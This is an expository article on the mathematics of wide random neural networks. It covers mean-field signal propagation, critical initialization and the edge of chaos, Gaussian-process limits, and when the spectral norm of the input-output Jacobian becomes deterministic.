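# Infinite-width limits of deep networks and the spectral norm of the Jacobian

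## Random wide networks, the Jacobian and what concentration means

A neural network is a function made of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers its layer receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to that sum. The number of neurons in a layer is the width n, and the number of layers is the depth L. Training starts from randomly drawn weights, so an untrained network is a random function that differs from one draw to the next.

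Infinite-width theory studies these random functions as n grows. Many of their properties vary less and less from draw to draw and approach values determined by the design alone, while others stay random at any width. Averages over neurons are the easiest to handle because random errors cancel. The spectral norm of the input-output Jacobian is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a small change of its input. It is harder to handle because it is a maximum over all directions, and taking a maximum does not cancel errors as averaging does.

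### The network and its weights

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, use a standard set-up in which every layer has the same width. The input is a vector x_0 of n numbers, and for each layer l from 1 to L

h_l = W_l x_{l−1} + b_l,  x_l = φ(h_l).

Here W_l is an n × n matrix of weights, b_l is a vector of biases, and φ is the activation function, which acts on each coordinate separately. The entries of h_l are the pre-activations and those of x_l are the activations. Common choices of φ are tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σ_w²/n, and the biases are Gaussian with variance σ_b².

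Dividing the weight variance by n keeps the pre-activations at a stable size. Each pre-activation sums n independent terms, one per neuron in the previous layer, and the variances of independent terms add. Given the previous layer's activations, the variance of the pre-activation is therefore n × (σ_w²/n) × (the mean of their squares) + σ_b², and the factor n cancels. Without the division, a network with no biases, no nonlinearity and σ_w = 1 would multiply the typical squared pre-activation by n at every layer, or by 10³⁰ over ten layers of width 1,000. Dividing by n² instead would shrink it by the same factor.

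Some papers put the scaling outside the weights. *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit* (Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives the weights variance 1 and multiplies each matrix by 1/√n. The random function has the same distribution either way, and the choice matters only once training changes the weights.

### The Jacobian and backpropagated errors

Suppose the input moves by a small vector δx_0. The first layer's pre-activations then move by W_1 δx_0, since the bias does not change. The activation function multiplies each coordinate of that movement by its own slope at the current pre-activation. Let D_l be the diagonal matrix with the slopes φ′(h_l) on its diagonal. Then δx_1 = D_1 W_1 δx_0, and repeating the step through all the layers gives

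J = ∂x_L/∂x_0 = D_L W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D_1 W_1.

This is the chain rule in matrix form, with the first layer on the right because it acts first. J depends on the input because the slopes depend on the pre-activations. In a ReLU network every slope is 0 or 1, so the diagonal of D_l shows which neurons are active. These slopes depend on the same random weights that appear elsewhere in the product, so the factors of J are not obviously independent.

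Training uses J in the opposite direction. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the output is, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step against the derivative of ℓ. Write g for the gradient of ℓ with respect to the output x_L. A small change of the input changes the loss by

δℓ = gᵀ δx_L = gᵀ J δx_0 = (Jᵀ g)ᵀ δx_0,

so the gradient at the input is Jᵀ g, the output error multiplied by the transpose of the Jacobian. Backpropagation computes it one factor at a time, starting from the output: first D_L, then W_Lᵀ, then D_{L−1}, and so on down.

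The derivative for a single weight in layer l is the product of the activation that enters through that weight, the slope of the neuron it feeds, and the error backpropagated to that neuron. Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*, write the same dependence in terms of Jacobians between pre-activations, which changes only where the product begins and ends. For a weight near the input, the error has been multiplied by nearly every factor of Jᵀ. If those factors together shrink the error to almost nothing, the early layers hardly learn, which is the vanishing gradient problem. If they inflate it, the updates become too large to be useful, which is the exploding gradient problem.

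### Average stretch and worst-case stretch

The singular values s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … ≥ s_n ≥ 0 of J are the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ. Geometrically, J turns the unit sphere into an ellipsoid (a flattened one if some of them are zero), and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes. Rudelson and Vershynin (2010), in *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*, describe the two extreme ones as the best constants m and M in

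m‖v‖ ≤ ‖Jv‖ ≤ M‖v‖ for every vector v.

The smallest valid M is s_1, the spectral norm ‖J‖. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so ‖J‖ bounds how much an input perturbation can grow in the forward pass and how much an error can grow in the backward pass.

The mean squared singular value, (s_1² + … + s_n²)/n, is the average squared stretch ‖Jv‖² over random unit vectors v. It also equals the sum of the squared entries of J divided by n, so it is much easier to compute than the largest singular value. Pennington and colleagues point out that early recipes for random weights aimed to keep this average near 1. A random error vector then keeps its length on average, but particular error vectors may still grow or shrink a great deal.

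The 4 × 4 identity matrix and the diagonal matrix diag(2, 0, 0, 0) both have mean squared singular value 1. The identity leaves every vector unchanged, while the other matrix doubles the first coordinate and sets the other three to zero. In n dimensions, diag(√n, 0, …, 0) also has mean squared singular value 1, but its spectral norm is √n, which is 10 when n = 100. No n × n matrix J with the same mean has a larger spectral norm, since ‖J‖² is at most the sum of the squared singular values, which is n.

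Random matrices lie between these extremes, though closer to the second than one might expect. Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* gives a typical draw of a 10 × 10 Gaussian matrix, scaled so that the expected mean squared singular value is 1. The ten squared singular values range from 0.003 to 3.07. The matrix therefore stretches vectors in one direction by a factor of about 1.75 and shrinks vectors in another to about a twentieth of their length.

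### Self-averaging

The claim that a property of a random network "becomes deterministic" needs a definition. Let X_n be a random quantity that depends on the width and has a nonzero mean. It is self-averaging if its relative variance vanishes:

Var(X_n) / (E[X_n])² → 0 as n → ∞.

By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a single draw of X_n differs from its mean by more than a fraction ε of that mean is at most the relative variance divided by ε². When the relative variance is small, one large network is therefore enough to estimate the value for nearly all networks of that design. If the mean also approaches a nonzero constant c, then X_n converges to c in probability, meaning that the chance that X_n differs from c by more than any fixed amount goes to zero.

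The idea comes from the physics of disordered materials, where one large sample often has the same bulk properties as another. An average of n independent terms has a relative variance of order 1/n, which *Directed polymers and Randomness* calls strong self-averaging. It calls a slower decay weak self-averaging, and a relative variance that levels off at a constant no self-averaging. According to *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems*, the magnetic susceptibility of one random magnet model is not self-averaging at the critical temperature, because its relative variation from sample to sample does not shrink as the samples grow.

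Convergence in distribution is a weaker property. It requires only that the probability of falling below any given level approaches a limit, and the limiting distribution may be spread out. For example, a single rescaled weight, √n times an entry of W_l, has the same Gaussian distribution at every width, so it converges in distribution trivially, but its value in one network doesn't help predict its value in another.

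### One Gaussian matrix

Both behaviours occur in a single random matrix. Let G be an n × n matrix with independent Gaussian entries of mean zero and variance σ²/n. G represents one weight matrix without an activation function, and its entries are random at every width.

The mean squared singular value of G is a sum of n² independent squares divided by n. Its mean is σ² and its relative variance is 2/n², so it is self-averaging. The squared stretch of a fixed unit vector u, ‖Gu‖², also concentrates, with mean σ² and relative variance 2/n. The spectral norm is the stretch in whichever direction the drawn matrix stretches most, and it converges to 2σ rather than σ. This is a case of the Bai–Yin theorem, which Rudelson and Vershynin state for entries of any distribution with mean zero, equal variance and a finite fourth moment.

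Rudelson and Vershynin sketch why the spectral norm stays bounded even though it is a maximum over infinitely many directions. Checking a finite grid of directions is enough if the grid is fine enough to approximate all the others, and the number of points this takes grows exponentially in n. For any single pair of grid directions u and v, uᵀGv is Gaussian with variance σ²/n, so the probability that it exceeds a constant multiple of σ is exponentially small in n. If the constant is large enough, this probability shrinks faster than the number of pairs grows, so it is unlikely that any pair exceeds the bound. This crude count gives the right order of magnitude, and sharper comparison arguments for Gaussian matrices show that the expected norm is at most 2σ at every width.

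The norm is also insensitive to any one entry. Moving the entries of G by a total Euclidean distance d changes ‖G‖ by at most d. For Gaussian matrices, this and the bound on the mean imply that the probability of ‖G‖ exceeding 2σ + δ is at most 2 exp(−nδ²/2σ²). Taken alone, that inequality would allow fluctuations of order n^(−1/2), and the true ones are smaller. Ma (2012), in *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues*, gives centring and scaling constants for the largest squared singular value of a Gaussian matrix. After rescaling to G and taking a square root, they amount to

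‖G‖ ≈ 2σ + 0.63 σ n^(−2/3) T,

where T is a random number whose distribution, the Tracy–Widom law, does not depend on n. Ma's constants and percentiles give the following values for σ = 1.

| Width n | 5th percentile of ‖G‖ | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.900 | 1.957 | 2.023 |
| 1,000 | 1.979 | 1.991 | 2.006 |
| 10,000 | 1.9956 | 1.9982 | 2.0013 |

Each tenfold increase in width narrows the range by a factor of about 4.6, so ‖G‖ is self-averaging. The magnified deviation n^(2/3)(‖G‖ − 2σ) converges only in distribution and remains random as n grows. The approximation is good even at modest sizes. In 40,000 simulated 100 × 100 matrices, Ma found 95.1% of the largest values below the predicted 95th percentile and 4.1% below the predicted 5th. Johnstone's 10 × 10 draw has norm 1.75, close to the median of 1.77 that the same formula gives for that size.

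The smallest singular value of G is not self-averaging. It shrinks towards zero roughly as σ/n, so it settles in absolute terms but not relative to its own size. Rudelson and Vershynin quote a theorem of Edelman that the probability of it lying below εσ/n tends to 1 − exp(−ε − ε²/2). About a tenth of draws therefore fall below 0.10 σ/n and another tenth above 1.37 σ/n. The ratio between these two thresholds is nearly fourteen, and increasing the width does not reduce it. The definition of self-averaging divides by the mean to account for this kind of relative variation.

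### Why the order of the limits matters

The phrase "in the limit of large networks" is ambiguous unless we specify how the width n and depth L grow. In the fixed-depth limit, n goes to infinity while L stays fixed; we can then increase L and study how the limiting values change. In the joint limit, n and L go to infinity together with the ratio L/n held constant.

The two can disagree because a difference of 1/n per layer is negligible for one layer but not for a number of layers comparable to n. For example, each factor in (1 − 1/n)^L differs from 1 by 1/n. If n grows first, the product tends to 1 for every L, and stays at 1 as L then grows. If L grows first, it tends to 0. If L = cn and both grow together, it tends to e^(−c).

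The limiting behavior of a product of random matrices depends on how width and depth grow. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, follow the squared length of a fixed vector through a product of L Gaussian matrices, scaled to preserve that squared length on average. At fixed depth L, the logarithm of the squared length tends to 0 as the width grows. At fixed width, it falls without bound as the depth grows. In the joint limit it stays random, so self-averaging fails. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a quantity as commuting weakly if the width-first and depth-first limits agree, and strongly if it has a single limit however width and depth go to infinity.

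When another size grows besides width and depth, the order of the limits must be chosen for it too. Li and colleagues study how a deep linear network transforms a set of m inputs. They take width and depth to infinity together with m fixed, and only then let m grow. They state that this is not a theorem about all three growing at once.

An actual network has a single finite width and depth, say n = 1,000 and L = 50, and these don't determine which limit describes it. A fixed-depth theorem guarantees a small error at depth 50 once the width is large enough, but the required width may increase with depth. Anyone applying such a theorem therefore has to consider L/n (here 0.05) as well as n.

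## How averages over neurons become deterministic, layer by layer

In a wide random network, the variance of a layer's pre-activations is nearly the same in every draw of the weights. The proof applies the law of large numbers once per layer. The same reasoning shows that the correlation between two inputs and the mean squared singular value of the Jacobian J also barely vary between draws. These results hold in the limit where width goes to infinity while depth stays fixed.

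### One layer at a time

Suppose we know the activations x_{l−1} of one layer but have not yet drawn the weights of the next. Each pre-activation in layer l is a sum of Gaussian weights multiplied by known numbers, plus a Gaussian bias, so it is exactly Gaussian with mean zero. Different neurons use different rows of W_l and different biases, which makes their pre-activations independent. They share the variance worked out earlier,

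Q_l = (σ_w²/n) Σ_j x_{l−1,j}² + σ_b².

This is true at any width. Q_l is still random because it depends on the weights of earlier layers, but only through an average over n neurons.

In the first layer, Q_1 depends on the input alone and is not random. The n pre-activations of layer 1 are therefore independent draws from one known Gaussian. Their values of φ(h)² have an average that sets Q_2, and by the law of large numbers this average differs from its expected value by an amount of order n^(−1/2). The neurons of layer 2 are then independent Gaussians whose variance is almost fixed, and the step repeats for layer 3 and every layer above it. Writing q_l for the limiting variance, we get

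q_l = σ_w² E[φ(√q_{l−1} z)²] + σ_b²,

where z is a standard Gaussian and the recursion starts from q_1 = Q_1.

At each layer, averaging over n neurons adds a new error of order n^(−1/2), and the recursion multiplies the existing error by its slope. If the number of layers is fixed, the total error is therefore also of order n^(−1/2). In a tanh network with σ_w² = 2.5 and σ_b² = 0.05, the variance settles near 1.06, where the slope is about 0.43. At width 1,000, the new error has a standard deviation of about 0.025, and the next layer reduces it to less than half that size. In a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2, the slope is exactly 1, so errors do not shrink from layer to layer, which matters when depth grows along with width.

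*Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) sets up the same argument for several inputs at once. A random covariance matrix replaces Q_l and concentrates around a deterministic one. Its fluctuations, of order n^(−1/2), cause the non-Gaussian corrections in a finite network.

### Origins in the physics of random networks

This approach is called mean-field theory because it replaces the individual inputs to a neuron with their distribution. It began with recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back into one another over time. *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks* (2018) traces these models to one that Amari introduced in 1972. *Chaos in random neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers, 1988) studied a continuous-time network with random asymmetric couplings and derived a mean-field theory that is exact for infinitely many neurons. The theory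 predicts that the network changes from a stationary state to chaos as the gain of its neurons rises past a critical value. For N tanh neurons with gain g and couplings of variance J²/N (here J is a number, not the Jacobian), *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) places this transition at gJ = 1.

A recurrent network is harder to analyse than a feedforward one because it reuses the same weights at every moment, so we can't treat them as independent of its current activity. In the early 1980s Geman and Hwang addressed this with a "chaos hypothesis", that the neurons of a large network behave as if they were nearly independent. (This is chaos in the sense of Boltzmann's gas theory, not the sensitivity to small changes that Sompolinsky and colleagues studied.) Geman and Hwang conjectured that the limit depends only on simple features of the weight distribution, such as its mean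 and variance.

*Universality in Randomly Connected Neural Networks* (Touboul, 2026) reviews what mathematicians have proved since. Geman and Hwang proved the case of linear interactions themselves, and a proof for a related model with Gaussian couplings followed thirteen years later. Touboul adds a theorem for noisy nonlinear neurons in continuous time, with independent couplings whose tails are about as thin as a Gaussian's. It shows that the probability of the population straying from the predicted limit is at most a constant divided by log n. This bound is weak, since log n is only about 14 for a million neurons, but in Touboul's simulations the population average varies between draws by only about n^(−1/2). No one has yet proved how a given neuron in this model behaves in one fixed draw of the couplings, even when the couplings are Gaussian. For the 1988 model, *Lyapunov spectrum of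 random neural networks* (2026) derives all the rates at which small perturbations grow or decay, not just the largest.

The proof above is so short because each layer of a feedforward network has newly drawn weights. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) brought the mean-field method to such networks in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) then used it to calculate how gradients behave and how far information travels in *Deep Information Propagation*.

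### How the size of one input settles

If the recursion for q_l converges, its limit q* satisfies

q* = σ_w² E[φ(√q* z)²] + σ_b².

Poole and colleagues distinguish two cases for tanh networks without biases. Tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged, so if σ_w < 1, every layer shrinks the signal and the variance goes to q* = 0. If σ_w > 1, small signals grow until the flattening of tanh limits them, and the variance settles at a positive q*. With any nonzero bias variance, there is a single stable fixed point, which is positive.

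Poole and colleagues found that convergence often takes only about four layers, and their simulations of individual networks of width 1,000 matched the theory well. In the tanh example above, a variance that starts at 0.8 becomes 0.935, 1.005, 1.038 and 1.053 over the next four layers, approaching q* = 1.064.

### Two inputs and the two phases

Now send two inputs, a and b, through the same network. Given the previous layer, their pre-activations at each neuron are jointly Gaussian, so the law of large numbers also fixes their covariance:

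q_ab,l = σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)] + σ_b².

Here u and v are Gaussians with the variances and covariance of the previous layer. Once both variances have settled at q*, only the correlation c_l = q_ab,l / q* still changes, and it follows the correlation map

c_l = F(c_{l−1}), with F(c) = (σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)] + σ_b²) / q*,

where u and v have variance q* and correlation c. If c = 1, then u = v, and the equation for q* gives F(1) = 1. Two inputs that have become identical stay identical. What happens to inputs that are nearly identical depends on the slope of F.

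To find the slope, note that changing the covariance of two Gaussians changes E[φ(u) φ(v)] at the rate E[φ′(u) φ′(v)], by integration by parts. The covariance is q*c, so the chain rule brings in a factor q* that cancels the one in the denominator:

F′(c) = σ_w² E[φ′(u) φ′(v)].

At c = 1 this becomes the layer gain,

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²].

The squared distance between the two pre-activation vectors, divided by n, is 2q*(1 − c), so each layer multiplies the squared distance by χ when c is near 1.

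In the ordered phase, where χ < 1, nearby inputs converge and c = 1 is a stable fixed point. In the chaotic phase, where χ > 1, nearby inputs separate and their correlation settles at a lower value c*. For tanh with a fixed bias variance, Poole and colleagues describe a competition between the biases, which raise the correlation because every input receives the same ones, and the weights and nonlinearity, which lower it. Stronger weights therefore lower c* towards zero. They call the chaos "transient" because a feedforward network has a finite number of layers.

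### The mean squared singular value of J

The layer gain χ is also the mean squared singular value of one layer's Jacobian, D_l W_l. The squared entries in row i of that matrix add up to about σ_w² φ′(h_i)², and averaging over the rows gives χ.

For the whole network, let A be the Jacobian of the layers below layer l. We want the sum of the squared entries of D_l W_l A, and the difficulty is that D_l depends on W_l. But the slope at neuron i depends on that neuron's weights only through their component along x_{l−1}. The components in the other n − 1 directions are independent of the slope, so for them we can average the weights and the slopes separately, which multiplies the sum by χ. The one remaining direction contributes a share of order 1/n, provided that ‖A‖ stays bounded as n grows. It does at fixed depth, because each weight matrix has norm close to 2σ_w and the slopes of tanh and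 ReLU never exceed 1. Repeating the step for every layer gives

(s_1² + … + s_n²)/n → χ^L.

This assumes that the variance starts at q*. Otherwise each layer has its own gain, calculated from its own q_l, and the limit is the product of the L gains.

Schoenholz and colleagues derived the corresponding rule for backpropagated errors, whose mean square is also multiplied by a factor χ at each layer. They assumed that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass. This is not strictly true, since backpropagation uses the transposes of the same matrices. It is plausible because the forward pass uses W_l only through its product with the single vector x_{l−1}, so the action of W_l on the other n − 1 directions remains as random as before. The theory of tensor programs later rigorously justified using the assumption under stated conditions.

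Schoenholz and colleagues also tested the prediction by measuring gradients in untrained networks with 240 layers of width 300, using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The squared gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rates. Near χ = 1 the measurements deviated from the theory, and the researchers attributed this mainly to the finite size of the networks.

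### Critical initialization for ReLU and tanh

The mean squared singular value vanishes exponentially with depth when χ < 1 and explodes when χ > 1. An initialization is critical if χ = 1 and q* is finite, and the set of critical initializations is called the edge of chaos. *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks* (2026) describes critical initialization as the standard prescription for keeping first-order perturbations from vanishing or exploding.

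In a ReLU network, half of the gates (the zeros and ones on the diagonal of D_l) are open on average, whatever the variance, so

q_l = (σ_w²/2) q_{l−1} + σ_b² and χ = σ_w²/2.

Only σ_w² = 2 gives χ = 1. The variance then grows by σ_b² at every layer, so it stays finite only without biases. Without them, every q is a fixed point and the network preserves the size of its input. As *Dropout Universality* (2026) notes, σ_w² = 2 is also the variance used in He initialization, which is widely used for ReLU networks. With σ_w² = 1, χ = 1/2, and after 50 layers the mean squared singular value is about 10⁻¹⁵. With σ_w² > 2, the variance grows without limit. Schoenholz and colleagues excluded ReLU from their theory because it can lack a fixed point.

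The slope of tanh depends on the size of its input, so weights and biases can compensate for each other. We can trace out the critical choices by picking q* and solving χ = 1 and the fixed-point equation for the two variances:

σ_w² = 1 / E[φ′(√q* z)²],  σ_b² = q* − σ_w² E[φ(√q* z)²].

For q* = 0.2, 0.5 and 1, this gives (σ_w², σ_b²) = (1.33, 0.005), (1.69, 0.038) and (2.15, 0.151). As q* goes to zero, the curve ends at (1, 0), which matches the condition gJ = 1 in the recurrent model. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, found that linear networks, like ReLU networks, have a single critical point, while two other S-shaped functions also have a critical curve.

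At the endpoint (1, 0), the variance has its fixed point at q* = 0 but approaches it slowly, roughly as 1/(2l) after l layers. The gain of layer l is then about 1 − 1/l, so the product of the gains over L layers falls in proportion to 1/L. The mean squared singular value therefore shrinks with depth even though χ = 1 at the fixed point. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, also found that the end-to-end Jacobian decays as a power of depth at this endpoint.

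### A tanh network on each side of the curve

With σ_b² = 0.05, a tanh network is critical at σ_w² ≈ 1.76. At σ_w² = 1 it is in the ordered phase, with q* = 0.194 and χ = 0.759, and at σ_w² = 2.5 it is in the chaotic phase, with q* = 1.064 and χ = 1.134. The table shows how two inputs that start with correlation 0.9 and variance q* change from layer to layer, along with the mean squared singular value of the layers they have passed through.

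| Layers passed | Correlation, σ_w² = 1 | Mean squared singular value, σ_w² = 1 | Correlation, σ_w² = 2.5 | Mean squared singular value, σ_w² = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.975 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.064 | 0.78 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 0.9996 | 0.0040 | 0.64 | 12 |
| 50 | 1.0000 | 0.000001 | 0.47 | 530 |

After 50 layers, the ordered network has shrunk a typical small change in its input to about a thousandth of its size, and its outputs for the two inputs are almost the same. The chaotic network has magnified a typical small change about 23 times. The correlation between its outputs for the two inputs is approaching c* ≈ 0.45, which is the limit for every pair of distinct inputs. Both networks therefore lose information about how similar the inputs were.

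### The depth scale

How quickly this happens depends on the slope of the correlation map at its stable fixed point. Let ε_l = c_l − c* be the remaining difference after l layers. When it is small, F is nearly a straight line and

ε_{l+1} ≈ F′(c*) ε_l.

The difference therefore decays as e^(−l/ξ), with the depth scale

ξ = −1 / ln F′(c*) = −1 / ln(σ_w² E[φ′(u) φ′(v)]),

where u and v have variance q* and correlation c*. One depth scale is the number of layers over which the difference falls by a factor of e, about 2.7.

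In the ordered phase c* = 1, so F′(c*) = χ, and correlations converge at the same rate as gradients vanish. For σ_w² = 1 the depth scale ξ is 3.6 layers. In the chaotic phase the two rates differ, because χ is the slope of the map at c = 1, while correlations converge to a value c* below 1. For σ_w² = 2.5 the slope at c* is 0.918 and ξ is about 12 layers, whereas the mean squared singular value grows by a factor of e every 8 layers. Schoenholz and colleagues proposed that a network can be trained only if its depth is not much larger than ξ, and their training experiments supported this.

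The variance has a depth scale of its own, which comes from the slope of the variance recursion,

χ + σ_w² E[φ(√q* z) φ″(√q* z)].

For tanh, the second term is negative because tanh and its second derivative have opposite signs. The slope is therefore below 1 on the critical curve away from its endpoint, so the variance still settles quickly even though ξ is infinite.

An infinite depth scale does not mean that correlations stop changing. At χ = 1 the straight-line approximation to F no longer gives any decay, so the next term takes over. Writing ε_l = 1 − c_l, for a smooth activation function,

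ε_{l+1} ≈ ε_l − ½ F″(1) ε_l²,

and ε_l falls roughly as 2/(F″(1) l). Inputs still converge, but as a power of depth and not exponentially. *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (2016) reached a related conclusion through kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two inputs. As the number of layers grows, the kernel of a fully connected network becomes degenerate for any nonlinear activation function.

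The location of the edge changes at finite width. The layer averages fluctuate, and for a single input, the weight variance that preserves its typical size exceeds the mean-field value by an amount of order 1/n. Researchers have disagreed about what happens to the distance between two inputs. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) places the finite-width edge at a larger weight variance than mean-field theory does, so a network tuned exactly to χ = 1 lies slightly on the ordered side.

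## The Gaussian-process limit: what becomes fixed and what stays random

As hidden layers widen, averages over their neurons converge to fixed values. Each output of the network stays random because it is a single weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, with new random weights in every draw, but its variance over those weights becomes deterministic. If the numbers of inputs and outputs are fixed, the same is true of every entry of the Jacobian J, so the spectral norm ‖J‖ also stays random.

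### One output on top of a wide layer

Take a network with n_0 inputs, L hidden layers of width n and a few outputs, and let n grow while everything else stays fixed. The output layer has no activation function, so each output is f(x) = wᵀx_L + b, where w holds n weights of variance σ_w²/n. Given the hidden layers, the values of f at any finite list of inputs are jointly Gaussian, since all of them are linear combinations of the same w and b. Their covariance is

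A(x, x′) = (σ_w²/n) Σ_j x_{L,j}(x) x_{L,j}(x′) + σ_b².

This is an average over neurons, so it approaches a deterministic value K(x, x′). The output therefore converges in distribution to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. K is the kernel of this process. Separate outputs have separate weights and become independent in the limit.

Let K_l(x, x′) be the limiting covariance of the pre-activations in layer l. The covariance recursion given earlier leads from each K_l to the next, starting from

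K_1(x, x′) = σ_w² (x·x′)/n_0 + σ_b²,

and the output has kernel K = K_{L+1}. Two very wide networks of the same design have nearly the same kernel, but the functions they compute are independent draws.

### From one hidden layer to many

Radford Neal proved the result for networks with one hidden layer in the 1990s. The output of such a network is a sum of independent, identically distributed terms, so the central limit theorem applies directly. In a deeper network, the neurons in a later layer depend on the same random earlier layers, and their pre-activations are only approximately Gaussian at finite width.

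*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) avoids this difficulty by taking the layer widths to infinity one at a time, so that each layer receives an exact Gaussian process from the one below. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proves the limit when all hidden layers grow at once, even at very different rates. The theorem requires a continuous activation function that grows at most linearly. It covers countable sets of inputs and does not address differentiability, so the Jacobian requires a separate theorem.

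A Gaussian process also gives predictions without training a network. Given training targets t with noise of variance σ_ε², the expected output at a new input x is

k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_ε² I)⁻¹ t,

where K is now the matrix of kernel values between training inputs and k(x) lists those between x and the training inputs. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Lee and colleagues found that the accuracy of trained networks approached that of this formula as width grew. Matthews and colleagues compared it with Bayesian inference in finite networks, mostly with three hidden layers of 50 neurons. The two agreed closely on five of six small datasets. On the sixth, which concerned the drag on yacht hulls, the finite network predicted better.

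### The ReLU kernel

For ReLU, the expectation E[φ(u) φ(v)] in that recursion has a closed form. Let the Gaussians u and v have variances q and q′ and correlation c = cos θ. As in the derivation of the layer gain, the derivative of the expectation with respect to the covariance is E[φ′(u) φ′(v)], which for ReLU is the probability that u and v are both positive. We can write u and v as projections of a two-dimensional Gaussian vector onto two directions at angle θ. Both are positive when the vector falls in the overlap of two half-planes, which is a wedge of angle π − θ, so the probability is (π − θ)/2π.

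At c = −1, u and v have opposite signs, so the product of their ReLUs is zero. Integrating up from there gives

E[φ(u) φ(v)] = √(qq′) ∫_θ^π ((π − s)/2π) sin s ds = (√(qq′)/2π) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

This is the arc-cosine formula, which Cho and Saul published in 2009. According to Matthews and colleagues, Cho and Saul's argument for applying the formula layer after layer was faulty, although the resulting recursion was correct.

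With critical initialization (σ_w² = 2, no biases), the orthogonal inputs x = (1, 1) and x′ = (1, −1) have K_1(x, x) = K_1(x′, x′) = 2 and K_1(x, x′) = 0. After one hidden layer the variances are still 2, and the covariance is 2 × 2/(2π) × 1 = 2/π ≈ 0.64, a correlation of 0.32. These numbers are the same for every very wide network of this design, but they determine little about the outputs of any one network. If f(x) = 1 in a particular network, the best guess for f(x′) is 0.32, with a standard deviation of 1.34.

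Repeating the step gives the correlation at greater depths.

| Hidden layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the outputs | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

### The Jacobian becomes a Gaussian matrix

The argument for the output also works for its gradient. Let M = ∂x_L/∂x_0 be the n × n_0 Jacobian of the hidden layers. The gradient of f is Mᵀw, so once we have drawn the hidden layers it is exactly Gaussian, with covariance (σ_w²/n) MᵀM. As n grows, this covariance becomes deterministic, because its size is fixed at n_0 × n_0 and its entries are averages over neurons, but the gradient stays random because w does.

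Kim and Yang (2024), in *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network*, proved that the output and its gradient converge jointly to a Gaussian process. They also showed that the gradient's covariance comes from differentiating the kernel:

Cov(∂f(x)/∂x_i, ∂f(x′)/∂x′_j) → ∂²K(x, x′)/∂x_i ∂x′_j.

Their theorem assumes a single output and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Favaro, Hanin and colleagues cover ReLU and several outputs in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (2023). For a critical ReLU network at a nonzero input, they calculate that derivatives in directions v and v′ have limiting covariance (2/n_0) v·v′. Partial derivatives along different coordinates are therefore independent in the limit, each with variance 2/n_0.

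With d outputs, J then converges in distribution to a d × n_0 matrix of independent Gaussians with variance 2/n_0. The spectral norm is a continuous function of the entries, so ‖J‖ converges in distribution to the norm of that random matrix. Since the matrix has a fixed size, its norm remains random. This limit does not depend on depth. Away from criticality, the variance of each entry becomes (σ_w²/n_0) χ^L, where χ = σ_w²/2 is the layer gain. This rescales ‖J‖ without changing its relative spread.

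### One input and one output

With n_0 = d = 1, J is a single number, the slope of f, and ‖J‖ = |J|. The slope tends to a Gaussian with mean zero and some variance s², which is 2 for a critical ReLU network. Its absolute value has

mean s√(2/π) ≈ 0.80 s and variance s²(1 − 2/π) ≈ 0.36 s².

The relative variance is therefore π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.57, whatever s is. Widening the network brings the distribution of |J| closer to this limit but does not narrow it. In a critical ReLU network, |J| is below 0.18 in about a tenth of draws and above 2.33 in another tenth, so networks of identical design can differ in |J| by a factor of thirteen.

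The mean squared singular value, which here is J², isn't self-averaging either, because its relative variance tends to 2 rather than 0. In the earlier calculation it converged to χ^L because it averaged over n singular values, but here there is only one.

### Three cases of input and output dimension

If the network keeps one output while the number of inputs n_0 grows, J is still a single row, and its spectral norm is the length of the gradient. In the critical ReLU limit, the squared length is 2/n_0 times a sum of n_0 squared standard Gaussians. It has mean 2 and relative variance 2/n_0, so the length approaches √2 as n_0 grows. At fixed depth, this also holds if n_0 grows along with n, because backpropagation then multiplies the squared length of the error at each layer by an average over many neurons, and each average approaches a constant.

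| Inputs | Outputs | Behaviour of ‖J‖ as the hidden layers widen |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Fixed number | Stays random; the limit is the norm of a Gaussian matrix of fixed size |
| Growing number | One | Self-averaging; the gradient's length tends to √2 in a critical ReLU network |
| Proportional to n | Proportional to n | Can converge to a constant, as it does for a single Gaussian matrix, where the constant is 2σ |

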